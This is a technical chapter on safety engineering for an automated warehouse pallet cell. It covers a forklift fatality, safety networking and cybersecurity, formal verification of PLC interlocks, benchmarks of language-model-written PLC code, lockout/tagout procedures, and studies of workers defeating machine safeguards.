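Strips of plastic wrap often tore off the pallets and stuck to the forks of the plant's driverless forklifts. If a strip hung in front of a sensor, the forklift stopped and sounded an alarm until someone removed the strip. The manual told workers to press the emergency stop before removing the strip, after which the forklift needed a manual reset. If they skipped this step, the forklift started moving again as soon as the strip was gone.

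A 45-year-old dock coordinator, who had worked there for about a year, apparently bent or knelt under the raised forks to pull out a strip without pressing the emergency stop. The sensors did not cover that space. When the strip came loose, the forks came down and crushed him against the vehicle. A colleague found him slumped over it and had to press the emergency stop because the vehicle had started moving again.

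Nobody saw the accident, and the report is based on preliminary data. It recommends that employers train workers and check that they follow the procedure. Schoonover, Rappin and colleagues, in *FACE Investigations Make Recommendations to Improve the Safety*, add that employers should include the maker's safety requirements in their written procedures. The forklift already had warning signs against standing under the forks.

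The design deserves more of the blame than these recommendations suggest. Clearing plastic was a frequent job, and the quickest way to do it removed the only thing keeping the forks still. The forklift could have required a manual reset after every obstacle stop, or at least before lowering its forks. According to Claims Journal, the plant later bought long-handled cutting tools so that workers could stay out from under the forks. That helps, but only if someone fetches the tool. With better pallet wrapping, workers would have had to go near the forks less often.

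### Fleet software and the truck's own protection

Fleet software assigns pallets to trucks, plans their routes and sets who goes first at a crossing. It is meant to keep goods moving, and is usually ordinary software with no performance level. Each truck has a separate onboard protection system that connects its scanner to its brakes through safety-rated controls and can stop the truck regardless of any commands it has received from the fleet software.

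*An indoor DSO-based ceiling-vision odometry system for indoor industrial environments* (2024) describes a prototype transport robot that navigates by camera and drives at about 1.4 metres per second. When a safety scanner detects an obstacle nearby, the controllers inside the wheels slow the robot. Because this response runs at the lowest level of the system, an error in the navigation computer should not prevent it.

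With this division, many mistakes in the fleet software only cause delays. If it sends two trucks into the same aisle from opposite ends, both stop. Other mistakes are dangerous because the on-board protection does not cover them. The software might send a truck into the pallet cell while someone is crouching behind a pallet, where the scanner cannot detect them. Permission to enter the cell therefore has to come from the safety PLC. Similarly, a speed limit that people rely on at a blind corner should not exist only as a setting in the fleet software.

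Some fleet software now learns from data. Amazon announced in July 2025 that it had more than a million warehouse robots and that a learned model called DeepFleet would coordinate them, cutting their travel time by 10%. A scanner and brakes that work independently of such a model can still stop a robot if the model sends a bad command. But the model can change how often robots pass a doorway or brake hard near people, so the integrator's estimates of people's exposure to hazards may no longer be accurate, even though nobody has altered a safeguard.

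Faster traffic can also injure people without a collision. In 2020 the investigative outlet Reveal reported, from Amazon's internal records, that serious injuries were about 50% more common at its warehouses with robots than at those without. It blamed the higher work quotas the robots made possible. Amazon disputed this account and said it was unusually thorough in recording injuries. Thorough recording could explain why Amazon's rates were higher than other companies', but it would explain the gap between Amazon's own warehouses only if those with robots recorded injuries more thoroughly. The comparison still does not prove that robots caused the additional injuries, since the two groups of warehouses may also have differed in their goods or staff.

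Public records cannot settle the matter. Schoonover and colleagues note that US injury data have no standard code for robots and do not describe in detail how such injuries happened. Detailed investigations are also rare. Claims Journal found only two other robot deaths in the FACE database, from 1984 and 2001, far fewer than Layne found in a keyword search.

### Sending safety signals over a network

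A truck cannot trail a cable, so the cell must send it permission to enter by radio. Ordinary networks lose, delay and damage messages. Engineers therefore treat the network as a "black channel", which means the devices at each end do the checking and nothing relies on the network itself.

Each safety message carries a sequence number, so the receiver can detect missing, repeated or out-of-order messages. It also carries a checksum, which no longer matches if interference has changed the message. If the receiver gets no valid message before its time-out expires, the machine stops, as it would if someone had cut a wire.

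The time-out adds to the stopping distance. If the connection fails just as a person breaks the light curtain, the machine keeps moving until the time-out expires. With a time-out of 100 milliseconds, a person walks another 160 millimetres and a truck at 1.5 metres per second travels another 150. The integrator therefore has to use the full time-out in the distance formula, even if most messages arrive much sooner. A shorter time-out saves space but causes needless stops whenever the network is slow.

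In *Converging Safety and Security*, Beuster, Doebbert and Scholl (2026) measured these delays between a wireless gateway and a PLC over three kinds of network. They sent 10,000 messages for each arrangement, in an office with other Wi-Fi networks running. The table shows the results with safety checks and the strongest security they tested. The last column shows how far a person walks during the longest delay.

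| Network | Average delay | Longest delay | Walking distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ethernet cable | 4.1 ms | 9.8 ms | 16 mm |
| Wi-Fi 6 | 5.5 ms | 76.8 ms | 123 mm |
| Private 5G | 30.9 ms | 59.4 ms | 95 mm |

Wi-Fi was much faster than 5G on average but had occasional long delays. Beuster and colleagues conclude that private 5G may suit safety functions better because its delays stay within a predictable range. The evidence is limited, because 10,000 messages sent 50 milliseconds apart cover only about eight minutes, and a warehouse runs for thousands of hours. They plan to repeat the tests with heavy traffic and more devices. The cable was far better than either, which is a good reason to use radio only for the trucks and to keep each truck's scanner wired directly to its brakes.

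### Why a cyberattack is a safety hazard

A checksum detects accidental damage to a message, but an attacker who forges one can calculate a matching checksum. Someone who got into the warehouse network could falsely signal to a truck that the cell was empty, or raise the arm's speed limit so that the light curtain was too close for the arm to stop before a person reached it. Either attack would put people at risk even though every device was working as designed.

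From 20 January 2027, the European Union's Machinery Regulation will require that connecting a machine to other devices does not lead to a hazardous situation. Beuster and colleagues explain that a draft standard, EN 50742, sets out how to meet this requirement. It grades protection by what could happen to people if someone corrupted a safety function:

| Level | Protects against |
|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing specific, because the system is isolated or an attack could not affect safety |
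| 1 | Accidents and low-effort interference |
| 2 | Deliberate manipulation by moderately capable attackers |
| 3 | Sophisticated attackers in highly connected systems |

A possible level 4 would cover highly exposed systems where an attack could have critical effects on safety.

In their tests, Beuster and colleagues protected messages with an authentication code, which resembles a checksum but requires a secret key, so an attacker without the key cannot produce a valid code. The calculation added only about 0.4 milliseconds on the radio link between the sensor and the gateway. The extra data was a bigger problem because it reduced the number of devices that could share one radio track from eight with no protection to four with safety checks and two with authentication as well. A warehouse with many wireless sensors may therefore need more radio equipment or slower updates, and slower updates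 require larger safety distances.

Robot integrators have similar duties. Hartmann and colleagues report that ISO 10218-2:2025 requires an assessment of cyber threats and measures against unauthorised access to the controls, neither of which was in the 2011 edition. The new edition also sets rules for controlling a robot remotely, including when local control takes priority. ISO 11161 already protects a technician who has taken local control of a conveyor by requiring that the central system be unable to override that control.

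Encryption and authentication do not stop an attacker from jamming the radio. If the radio is jammed, the time-outs stop the trucks, which is safe as long as they are carrying their loads low and are not blocking an emergency exit. The integrator has to plan where the trucks may stop and how people will move them by hand.

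## Checking the system before it starts work

The pallet cell now has a specification, a circuit, a layout and a network, any of which could contain a mistake. Engineers therefore check whether the cell meets its specification (verification) and whether it protects people in real use (validation). A cell can pass verification but fail validation, for example if its specification allows a restart while someone is hidden behind the pallet.

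### From the specification to the warehouse floor

The checks that take the least work come first. An engineer can correct a sentence in a specification in minutes, but correcting a badly placed light curtain may mean moving a fence.

| Check | What people do | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Specification review | Someone who did not write it compares each safety function with the risk assessment | A hazard nobody thought of |
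| Calculation check | A second engineer recalculates the failure rates and safety distances | Wrong data from a supplier, or wiring that differs from the drawing |
| Software test | Programmers run each module, then the whole program, with chosen inputs | Sequences of inputs that nobody chose |
| Simulation | The program controls a computer model of the cell | Anything the model gets wrong |
| Factory acceptance | The integrator runs the assembled cell at its own works while the customer watches | The warehouse's own trucks, network and people |
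| Site acceptance | The integrator tests every safeguard again in the warehouse | Wear, and failures too rare to appear during the test |
| Stopping measurement | A technician times the arm in the worst case | Later changes to the load, speed or brakes |

Simulating the cell before building it is called virtual commissioning. On every scan, the PLC program reads the model's sensors and sets the outputs, and the model moves the virtual arm and trucks in response. The integrator can make a virtual truck break down in the opening a hundred times without putting anyone at risk. But the model relies on an assumed stopping time for the arm. If the real arm takes longer to stop, a light curtain that looked well placed in the simulation may be too close to it.

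Factory acceptance uses the real arm and the real gate. The integrator then takes the cell apart, ships it and rebuilds it, and an electrician may swap two wires by mistake, so a cell that passed at the factory can still have a fault on site. At site acceptance, testers open the gate, interrupt the light curtain and press every emergency stop button, checking each time that the right machines stop. Annex G of the 2025 robot standard helps with this. Hartmann and colleagues describe it as a table for assessing whether a robot or application meets each design and safety requirement.

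Stopping time is measured last because it depends on the final speed, gripper and load. Suppose the highest of ten results is 0.55 seconds. The curtain then has to be at least (1,600 × 0.55) + 128 = 1,008 millimetres from the danger. A curtain at 1,088 millimetres, the position that allows for wear, passes. If the curtain is at 928 millimetres, the integrator must move it farther away or make the arm stop faster before anyone starts work.

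### Putting faults into the gate circuit

Opening a cell's gate when nothing is broken shows only that the stop works without faults. The gate's two-channel circuit is meant to work even with a fault in it, so testers also create faults on purpose, which is called fault injection. The standard for this is ISO 13849-2. Its 2012 edition (ISO, 2012) set out the whole procedure, from a validation plan and fault lists to analysis and then testing. The draft of the next edition (ISO, 2026) keeps the fault lists but moves the general procedure to ISO 13849-1.

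The lists state whether an engineer may rule out each fault. An engineer must always allow for a wire breaking or a contactor failing to open, but may rule out a short circuit between two wires if, for example, they run in separate cables. At PL e, the engineer cannot rule out mechanical or electrical faults in the gate switch, such as a broken link between the contacts and the part that the gate moves. The pallet gate therefore needs a second switch, even if the first has two contacts.

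The tests for the gate function could look like this:

| Fault | How the tester creates it | Required result |
|---|---|---|
| Cut wire | Disconnects one channel while the arm is running | The arm stops and cannot restart until someone repairs the wire |
| Short circuit between channels | Joins the two signal wires | The safety PLC detects its test pulses on the wrong channel and stops the arm |
| Stuck gate switch | Holds one switch in the closed position and opens the gate | The other switch stops the arm, and the PLC blocks a restart |
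| Welded contact | Holds one contactor in by force and opens the gate | The other contactor cuts the power, and the PLC blocks a restart |
| Lost network | Disconnects the radio link while a truck is driving in | The truck and the arm stop within the time-out, and neither restarts by itself when the link returns |

A tester cannot simulate a welded contact by bridging the contactor's main terminals with a wire, because the linked monitoring contact would still move normally and the PLC would have no fault to detect. Everyone has to stay out of the arm's reach during these tests. Afterwards the testers must remove every bridge and repeat the ordinary gate test, because a forgotten wire is itself a dangerous fault.

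A test that disconnects the radio covers only one kind of network failure. ISO's draft lists eight, including delayed, repeated and wrongly addressed messages. Integrators would struggle to produce most of them, but they do not normally have to, because ISO does not ask them to repeat a supplier's validation of a device. They still have to test their own settings, such as the time-out and the pairing of the two gate inputs.

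Radiation can flip a single bit in a controller's memory without leaving any damage to find. According to ISO's draft, ordinary memory tests are ineffective against these errors. Comparing two channels works well because such an error is unlikely to affect both in the same way.

### Searching every sequence of inputs

The circuit can pass all these tests even if the program has a mistake that appears only after a particular sequence of events. The interlock below is written in Structured Text, a common PLC language. The PLC runs all four lines on every scan.

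```
1  IF start AND ready THEN motion := TRUE; END_IF;
2  IF reset THEN ready := TRUE; END_IF;
3  IF gate_open AND NOT was_open THEN ready := FALSE; motion := FALSE; END_IF;
4  was_open := gate_open;
```

Line 1 starts the arm if someone presses start after a reset, and line 2 records the reset. Line 3 stops the arm and cancels the reset when the gate opens. Line 4 stores the gate's position for the next scan.

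A tester opens the gate while the arm is running, and the arm stops. After the tester closes the gate, the arm stays still until someone presses reset and then start. The program passes both tests, but line 3 has a fault. It responds only when the gate opens, so it doesn't detect a gate that is already open.

Formal verification can find this fault because it uses mathematics to check a program in every possible case, not just the ones a tester picks. The engineer first states a property, here "no motion while the gate is open". As a formula that must be true at the end of every scan, it is:

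NOT (motion AND gate_open)

A model checker then searches for a way to break the property. It starts with all the stored values false and tries all eight combinations of the three inputs, which can leave the program in three different states. From each of these it tries all eight combinations again. On the third scan it reaches a state that breaks the property, and it prints the sequence that led there:

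| Scan | Gate | Button pressed | ready | motion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Opens | None | False | False |
| 2 | Still open | Reset | True | False |
| 3 | Still open | Start | True | True |

In the warehouse, someone would be inside the cell while a colleague pressed reset and start without closing the gate. The programmer can correct line 3 by deleting "AND NOT was_open". The checker then finds that the program can reach only four states. The arm is not moving with the gate open in any of them, which proves the property for any number of scans.

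The proof covers only the program's variables, so it does not account for a welded contactor or for the half second in which the arm is still moving after "motion" has become false. It also does not protect a person hidden behind the pallet, because the gate is closed in that accident and the property holds throughout. To cover that case, the engineer would have to anticipate it and write another property.

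Some checkers search only a fixed number of scans. According to *ESBMC-PLC+* (2026), the default checker in PLCverif, a tool from the particle physics laboratory CERN, works this way, so it can find violations but cannot prove that none will ever occur. With a limit of two scans, it would have passed the faulty interlock. Timers need a much higher limit. On a PLC with a 100-millisecond cycle, a fault that appears only after a four-second timer runs out takes about 41 scans to reach.

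### What CERN found

CERN has used PLCverif since 2019 and released it as open source in 2020 (Lopez-Miguel, Tournier and Fernandez, 2022, *PLCverif*). The tool translates a PLC program into a mathematical model and passes it to one of several model checkers.

Model checking has been used on a safety system similar to the pallet gate. CERN's SPS accelerator has 16 access zones, and the system has to keep people out of them while the beam is on. *Applying Model Checking to Highly-Configurable Safety Critical Software*, by Fernández, Lopez-Miguel and colleagues, describes how the system was checked. Each zone has a PLC that runs the same program with different settings, and the specification contains 106 formulas for 29 program modules.

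One module determines whether the doors and emergency handles in a zone are safe. Its inputs and settings can combine in about 2¹⁸⁴⁶ ways. The checker PLCverif checked 16 properties of the module in 41 seconds and found no violation. This was possible because it analyzes the program as a logical formula instead of testing each combination.

The tool found several discrepancies in a second module, which controls the change between beam and access. In one, the program was right and the formula in the documentation lacked a variable. In another, the program left variables out of the conditions for releasing an access key. CERN corrected this error before the system went into service. Some other modules had so many inputs and settings that the number of states became a problem even for the model checkers.

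These results do not show how many of the mistakes ordinary testing would have caught. Slides from CERN (2016) report that model checking found 14 problems in an earlier project, six of which CERN's tests could not have found. The sample is small and comes from people who develop the tool, but the faulty gate interlock shows how a reasonable test can miss such a problem.

CERN has also checked the personnel access system of GSI, a German accelerator centre. *Formal Verification of PLCs as a Service* (Lopez-Miguel, Fernández Adiego and colleagues, 2025) reports that the most common discrepancy across CERN's projects was an incomplete requirement, where the program did what the engineers wanted but the written requirement did not fully describe it. In a typical case, an output had to switch on under one requirement and off under another, and nobody had decided which took priority if both applied.

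The GSI program also used ready-made functions whose code the PLC's manufacturer keeps secret. The team simulated these functions, wrote its own versions and proved that the copies behaved the same way in the simulated scenarios. If an original function behaves differently from its copy in some other situation, a proof about the whole program could be wrong there.

### Computing the interlock from a model

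Model checking finds mistakes in logic that someone has already written. In the 1980s, Peter Ramadge and Murray Wonham developed supervisory control theory, which computes the logic from a model of the machines.

The engineer describes each machine as a set of states and the events that move it between them, and marks which events the controller can prevent. In the pallet cell, the truck is away, on its way in, or in the opening, and the arm is either back or out, which makes six combinations. The controller can deny a truck permission to enter and keep the arm back, but it cannot prevent a truck that already has permission from arriving. The engineer forbids one combination, a truck in the opening with the arm out.

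The algorithm deletes that combination. It then deletes any combination that can lead to a deleted one through an event the controller cannot prevent. For example, it deletes the combination in which a truck is on its way in and the arm is out, because the truck might arrive before the arm is back. The algorithm also deletes combinations from which the cell could never finish a delivery, and repeats these steps until it finds nothing more to delete.

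Four combinations remain. The resulting logic gives no truck permission while the arm is out, and keeps the arm back from when a truck gets permission until it leaves. It is the least restrictive logic that prevents the collision, so the arm can work at all other times.

The same method forbids the arm to move at all if people can open the gate whenever they like, because the controller cannot prevent the gate from opening while the arm is moving. To get a useful result, the engineer has to add a lock that the controller operates, or include time in the model so that the arm can stop before the person reaches it.

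System size also limits the method, since ten machines with ten states each have ten billion combinations. The basic theory deals with one event at a time, but a PLC can read several changes in one scan, so translating the result into a PLC program takes care. Lopez-Miguel and colleagues write that computing programs this way would make formal verification redundant, but that tools for doing so are not widespread in industry. The first claim is too generous, because the result depends on the model. If the model has no event for a person walking in behind a truck, the logic will not protect that person, and the computation will not reveal the omission.

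### When a language model writes the program

Language models now write PLC programs for real projects. In *SemaPLC*, Tu, Wang and colleagues (2026), some of whom work for the robot maker KUKA, report that AI assistance cut PLC development time by an average of 45% in several internal KUKA projects. They do not say how the projects measured the saving.

The first check is whether programs written by language models do what the task requires. In *Compilation Is Not Correctness*, Chen, Hu and colleagues (2026) had eight language models write programs for 301 tasks, using four methods. About 84% of the programs compiled, but only 72% gave the same outputs as a reference program on every scan. When the models wrote the programs directly, the success rate fell from 87% on the shortest tasks to 49% on the longest.

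Chen and colleagues also measured how many faulty programs less thorough tests would have missed. Of 157 faulty programs, 98 would have passed a test that checked only the final scan, and 34 would have passed one that checked every fifth scan. An output that is wrong for only a few scans could still start an arm moving. Their own test covered only the input sequences they supplied, typically 15 scans per task, and did not use a physical machine.

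Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *PLCWorld*, went further and connected the programs to a simulated plant. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed the task in 84% of easy cases but only 25% of hard ones, in which independent jobs share equipment, as the arm and the trucks do. Among the hard cases that ran, its programs broke a safety rule in 32% of those involving material handling and 65% of those involving motion control. OpenAI has since released stronger models, so these percentages are probably out of date. Kim and colleagues have not compared their simulated plant with real equipment, and their safety rules cover only the hazards they modelled.

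One of the reported failures could happen with a stronger model too. An AI system generated both a program and the properties used to check it, and the program passed. In the simulated plant, however, the gripper never released the workpiece. Both the program and the properties required the receiving device to confirm that it had the part before the gripper opened, but the device could confirm this only after the gripper had opened. The check could not reveal the mistake because the properties contained it too.

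Tu and colleagues checked programs with PLCverif and found an average pass rate of 72.6% across seven language models. A program needed to satisfy only 80% of its properties to pass, so a gate program that satisfied four out of five could pass and still let the machine restart with the gate open. PLCverif also returned no verdict on any of the 174 properties in programs with timers, which functions such as muting depend on. PLC engineers found faulty criteria in 43 of the 117 benchmark tasks and had to correct them before testing.

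An integrator can reasonably let a language model draft the gate program, since the draft still has to pass the same reviews and tests as a human one. But someone other than the program's author has to derive the properties from the specification, and a second request to the same language model does not meet that requirement. Tu and colleagues' system also discards all earlier check results and starts checking again whenever the program changes, a rule worth copying when people write the program.

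### How long a test would have to run

The integrator might propose to skip the analysis and run the cell until its operating record is enough to prove it safe. The time this would take can be calculated with simple arithmetic.

If a safety function fails dangerously at a constant rate of λ per hour, the chance of seeing no failure in T hours is e^(−λT). To claim with 95% confidence that the true rate is below λ, the integrator needs a failure-free run so long that a function with a rate of λ would have only a 5% chance of surviving it:

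e^(−λT) = 0.05, so T ≈ 3 ÷ λ

| Rate to rule out, per hour | Failure-free hours needed | One machine | 1,000 machines |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁶ (upper limit of PL d) | 3 million | 342 years | 4 months |
| 10⁻⁷ (upper limit of PL e) | 30 million | 3,420 years | 3.4 years |
| 10⁻⁹ | 3 billion | 342,000 years | 342 years |

These times are for machines that run day and night. At the pallet cell's 4,800 hours a year, 1,000 cells would have to run for more than six years to support a claim of PL e. A single dangerous failure during that time would raise the requirement from 30 million hours to about 47 million. Every correction to the program restarts the count, so a machine that keeps learning might never complete it.

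The same reasoning applies to short tests. The humanoid robot came to a stable standstill in all 12 trials, but at 95% confidence its true failure rate for such stops could still be as high as 22%.

A test rig could open a gate every ten seconds instead of every ten minutes, which would make the test 60 times as fast for failures that depend on the number of openings. Faster cycling would not help much with failures that happen only in rare circumstances, such as a power surge or an unusual sequence of buttons.

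In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli of NASA concluded that statistical methods cannot measure the reliability of life-critical software because they require too much testing. If separate teams write several versions of a program and the versions vote, each needs to be only moderately reliable, provided that they fail independently. Butler and Finelli objected that nobody can establish this independence by experiment at the very low failure rates required of life-critical software.

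In *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini also considered other evidence, such as how quickly failures become rarer during development, how the system is built, and whether its makers followed good practice. They found that combining these kinds of evidence can justify a stronger claim than any one kind alone, but not one strong enough for the most demanding systems that rely on complex software. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the general functional safety standard, IEC 61508, highly recommends statistical testing at SIL 4 but recognises that such tests can hardly demonstrate ultra-high reliability.

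Operating experience can support a safety claim more easily for the pallet gate than for an aircraft. A fleet of 1,000 identical cells could support a claim of PL d within months, although people would have to enter the cells before that evidence existed. For PL e, operating experience comes too late to be the main argument. The integrator's best option is to keep the gate program so short that a person can read all of it and a model checker can search every state the program can reach.

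## Keeping safeguards working during use, repair and change

The pallet cell may run for 20 years after it passes its tests. In that time people will clean, repair and alter it, and look for quicker ways to work in it. More than half of the robot-related deaths Layne found in the United States happened during maintenance, so people need protection even when the arm has been taken apart.

### When opening the gate is not enough

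Someone who goes in to pick up a box relies on the gate function to keep the arm still. But a job such as replacing one of the arm's motors needs lockout, in which workers isolate the machine from its energy sources and lock the isolators, because the job takes hours, may involve removing a brake that holds the arm up, and could include work on the gate circuit itself.

The US rule, OSHA's *The control of hazardous energy (lockout/tagout)* (2019), covers servicing and maintenance wherever an unexpected start or a release of energy could injure someone. It exempts minor jobs during production if they are routine, repetitive and integral to production, and if the employer protects people effectively in another way. OSHA (2004) accepts a reliable control circuit as protection for these jobs. The exemption probably covers picking up fallen boxes six times an hour, but not dismantling a conveyor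 to free a roller. In doubtful cases the employer has to show that the exemption applies.

### Locking out the arm

OSHA requires workers to follow a fixed order. For the pallet arm, the steps could be:

1. **Prepare.** The technician reads the written procedure for this arm, which lists its energy sources, and warns the people who work nearby.
2. **Shut down.** The arm puts down its box, moves to a low resting position and stops normally.
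3. **Isolate.** The technician switches off the main electrical isolator and closes the compressed-air valve. Stop buttons and selector switches do not count as isolators, because they act only through the control circuit.
4. **Lock.** Everyone who will work on the arm fits a personal padlock and keeps the key.
5. **Deal with stored energy.** The technician releases or restrains whatever energy is left in the machine.
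6. **Verify.** The technician checks that the isolation has worked before anyone starts the job.

The fifth step is necessary because the arm can still move after someone has cut off every supply.

| Stored energy | Where it is | How to make it safe |
|---|---|---|
| Gravity | A raised arm, or a box in the gripper | Rest the arm on a stand before removing a motor or brake |
| Air pressure | Hoses and tanks behind the closed valve | Vent them and check that the gauge reads zero |
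| Springs | A spring that helps a joint carry its weight | Fit the maker's locking pin or release the tension |
| Electric charge | Capacitors in the motor drives | Wait for the time the maker specifies, then measure the voltage |

HSE's *Maintenance of work equipment* likewise tells employers to release stored pressure and support parts that could fall. Even with a valve that holds a box by vacuum during a power failure, the vacuum may leak away an hour later and drop the box on someone, so the arm should put the box down before maintenance starts. Air pressure can also build up again behind a leaking valve, and OSHA requires workers to keep checking the pressure for as long as this could happen.

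To verify isolation, the technician should clear the cell, close and reset the gate, and then try to start the arm. If the gate is open, the arm will stay still even if the isolator has failed, because the gate function also keeps it stopped. The technician should also measure the voltage on the motor side of the isolator, using a meter that has just given a correct reading on a live supply.

Like trapped keys, personal locks protect people by preventing anyone from restoring power until the last person has come out and removed their padlock. A larger team can lock the isolator once and put the key in a box, which each person then locks with their own padlock. OSHA requires the person who fitted a lock to remove it. If that person has gone home, the employer may remove it under a documented procedure, after checking that they have left the site and trying to contact them. The employer must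 also make sure they know the lock has been removed before they start work there again.

Workers can only padlock a machine's power off if it has suitable isolators. In September 2020 a worker at a London recycling company went into a waste-sorting machine to repair a mesh. Nobody had isolated it from all its power sources, and someone switched it on by mistake, trapping him between a conveyor and a metal bridge. HSE found that the company had not provided a suitable means of isolating the machine, according to rradar's *Isolation and maintenance of machinery and plant*.

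American inspectors find problems with lockout procedures and training far more often than missing locks. Occupational Health & Safety's *Lockout/Tagout's Evidence Gap* (2026) counts 4,771 lockout violations in the 2025 fiscal year. Of these, 1,491 concerned procedures, 1,000 training and 920 periodic inspections, while almost none concerned a missing lock. These figures do not prove that missing locks rarely injure people, because inspectors can check files on any day but see a lockout only during a repair. A missing procedure can also be dangerous, since a technician may need it to find the second air valve. OSHA requires an authorised worker other than the one using the procedure to inspect each procedure at least once a year.

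### Finding a fault with the power on

Some faults appear only while the machine is running. For example, boxes might twist and jam at a bend in the cell's conveyor, and nobody can tell why by looking at the jam after the conveyor has stopped.

OSHA (2007) considered a similar case at a metalworking plant. Maintenance workers stood inside the rear guard of a running punch press to look for tiny imperfections in its dies, then left and locked the press out for the repair. OSHA replied that inspecting the press this way would most likely break the rule. Workers may remove their locks to test a machine, but they must first clear away tools and get everyone out, and they must isolate and lock it again afterward. If the job can't be done from outside, the employer has to protect the workers by other means, such as a camera, a transparent barrier, a restraint that keeps them out of reach, or a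 control that occupies both hands.

For the twisted boxes, a camera above the bend would let the technician watch at full speed from outside the fence. If that is not enough, someone may have to stand beside the conveyor while it moves slowly. HSE's *Control definitions for limited powered movement* sets strict limits for such a mode on printing machines. With the guards open, the cylinders may move only while someone holds down a button, by at most 25 millimetres per press or at up to one metre a minute. HSE allows looser limits if the strict ones would stop the machine from doing its job and the risk does not rise substantially. That flexibility is sensible, because people will look for a way around a mode that is too slow to use.

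In both the US and Europe, workers are expected to isolate a machine and lock it off for an ordinary repair. Practice differs most for maintenance that needs the machine running. British rules then let the employer limit its power, speed or range of movement, or add other protection, according to Avensure's *Employers’ How-to Guide*. The European Union's *Directive 2006/42/EC* (2006), which the new Machinery Regulation replaces, also requires the maker to design for the people who clean, adjust and repair a machine, because it counts them as operators.

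Under the US lockout/tagout rule, no control circuit counts as an isolator, however reliable it is. In 2016 OSHA made an exception for a single task, grinding the rolls of a mill at a Nucor steel plant in Connecticut. OSHA's request for public comment, *The Control of Hazardous Energy (Lockout/Tagout)* (2019), describes the case. Whoever held a trapped key controlled the restart, and monitored safety relays kept the machine off. OSHA allowed this after finding that workers kept personal control of the restart, could verify that the power was off, and could account for everyone exposed.

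A 2016 American consensus standard goes further and allows such alternatives to lockout after a documented risk assessment, although lockout remains the primary method. The law may come to allow them too, as Safety+Health's *Trump administration issues latest regulatory agenda* (2026) reports that OSHA planned to propose an updated rule by November 2026, probably covering computer-based controls. Until a final rule takes effect, an American warehouse cannot use its PL e gate as a substitute for lockout when someone replaces a motor.

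### How often people defeat safeguards

Defeating a safeguard means deliberately disabling or bypassing it, for example by fixing a spare actuator to the gate switch so that the switch registers the gate as closed when it is open. Two German studies have tried to find out how common this is.

The first, *Bypassing of protective devices on machinery* (Apfeld, Huelke and colleagues, 2006), combined a questionnaire for about 1,000 safety experts with an investigation of about 200 machines. Its best-known result is the experts' estimate that people had defeated 37% of protective devices. *Bypassing and defeating protective devices of machines* (Lüken, Paridon and Windemuth, 2006) shows that this estimate came from 940 questionnaires. The investigation of machines could not have produced it, because inspectors chose the machines after finding or hearing of a defeated safeguard. The cases do help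 explain why people defeat safeguards. Some machines had modes that nobody could use without defeating a safeguard, and operators rated the resulting danger much lower than inspectors did.

The second study is DGUV's *Current figures on the defeating of safeguards*.

| | 2006 study | 2020–2022 survey |
|---|---|---|
| Who answered | 940 questionnaires, from experts at insurers' training centres | 839 people reached through trade fairs, seminars, trade press and social media |
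| Industry | Metalworking | All sectors |
| What they estimated | Share of protective devices | Share of machines |
| Defeated temporarily | 23% | 17.2% |
| Defeated permanently | 14% | 10% |
| Total | 37% | 27.2% |

One total is a share of machines and the other is a share of safeguards, so comparing them does not show that defeating fell by a quarter. If ten machines have four safeguards each, and workers have defeated one safeguard on each of four machines, then 40% of the machines are affected but only 10% of the safeguards. The surveys also covered different industries, and the newer survey's estimate for wood and metal firms alone was 39.6% of machines.

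Both totals are also averages of opinions. People may have chosen to answer the newer survey because they had seen many defeated safeguards, which would push the estimate up. But most respondents were safety professionals, and workers may hide defeated safeguards from them, which would push it down. Nobody knows which effect is larger. The surveys are good evidence that defeating safeguards is common, but they can't reliably establish its exact rate or any trend.

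The newer survey is more useful for deciding where to look for defeated safeguards. When asked which jobs most often led people to defeat safeguards, 63.3% of respondents named finding and clearing faults, 52.1% setting up and 51.1% repair. Movable guards, such as interlocked gates, had the highest figure, with 45.4% of respondents saying that people defeated them frequently or permanently, compared with 14.9% for devices such as light barriers. The pallet cell's gate is therefore more likely to be defeated than its light curtain.

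Managers often know that safeguards have been defeated. Respondents estimated that people had defeated safeguards on 33% of machines in companies where managers tolerated it and on 22.9% where they did not. Accidents caused by defeating had happened in 36.8% of the companies where managers tolerated it and 17.9% of the others. The same people reported the tolerance, the defeating and the accidents, so someone who watched a company closely might have reported more tolerance and more defeating. Small firms also had more of both, which could explain part of the link. DGUV is also careless in places. It puts everyone who would tolerate defeating, 18.6% of respondents, in firms with fewer than 50 employees, although only 14% of respondents worked in or for such firms.

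Manufacturers can set a bad example too. Of the respondents, 21.3% had seen a manufacturer's staff defeat a safeguard, usually during installation or testing, and a few reported machines that arrived with substitute actuators. The warehouse should therefore test the gate after every service visit and ask what spare actuators came with the cell.

### Removing the reason to defeat the gate

Defeating a safeguard that gets in the way of a necessary job is foreseeable misuse. KANBrief's *Machine safety* (2012), an article from Germany's commission for safety and standards, therefore recommends that designers first remove the incentive to defeat safeguards, and only then make them harder to defeat and tampering easier to detect.

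The integrator can assess the incentive to defeat a safeguard by asking, for each job, whether people can do it with the safeguard working and what they would gain by defeating it. Suppose each entry through the gate stops production for 40 seconds while the arm puts down its box, the lock opens and someone resets the cell. Six entries an hour add up to four minutes, or 32 minutes in an eight-hour shift. A worker with a quota has a strong reason to save that time.

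| Job | What defeating would gain | Incentive | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picking up a fallen box | Up to 32 minutes a shift | High | Hatch in the fence, quicker restart |
| Finding out why boxes jam | The job becomes possible | Very high | Camera and a slow conveyor mode |
| Wiping the overhead camera | A shorter walk and no restart | Medium | Camera that swings out over the fence |
| Checking a new stacking pattern | A view of the arm at full speed | Medium | Window beside the pallet |

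The second job needs attention first, because discipline won't help if the cell offers no safe way to do it. The integrator could add a jam-clearing mode in which the contactors keep power off the arm, no truck may enter, and the conveyor creeps forward only while the worker holds a button. The worker would select this mode with a key switch. Pilz says European rules allow each position of such a switch to enable only one mode, and turning the switch must not start anything. The chosen mode also has to override every other control except the emergency stop. Otherwise the main conveyor's controller could restart the rollers while someone's hand is between them.

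Better access may save more time than a new mode. If the hatch and sloping floor halve the number of entries, the lost time falls to 16 minutes a shift. Moving the gate closer to where boxes fall would also help, as long as the safety distance is still large enough.

A simple magnetic switch may respond to any magnet of the right strength, so a worker can defeat it by taping one to it. A coded switch responds only to a matching actuator, and one with an individual radio tag does not respond even to an actuator from the next gate. But someone can still unscrew the correct actuator and fix it to the switch while the gate is open. Hidden or one-way screws make this harder.

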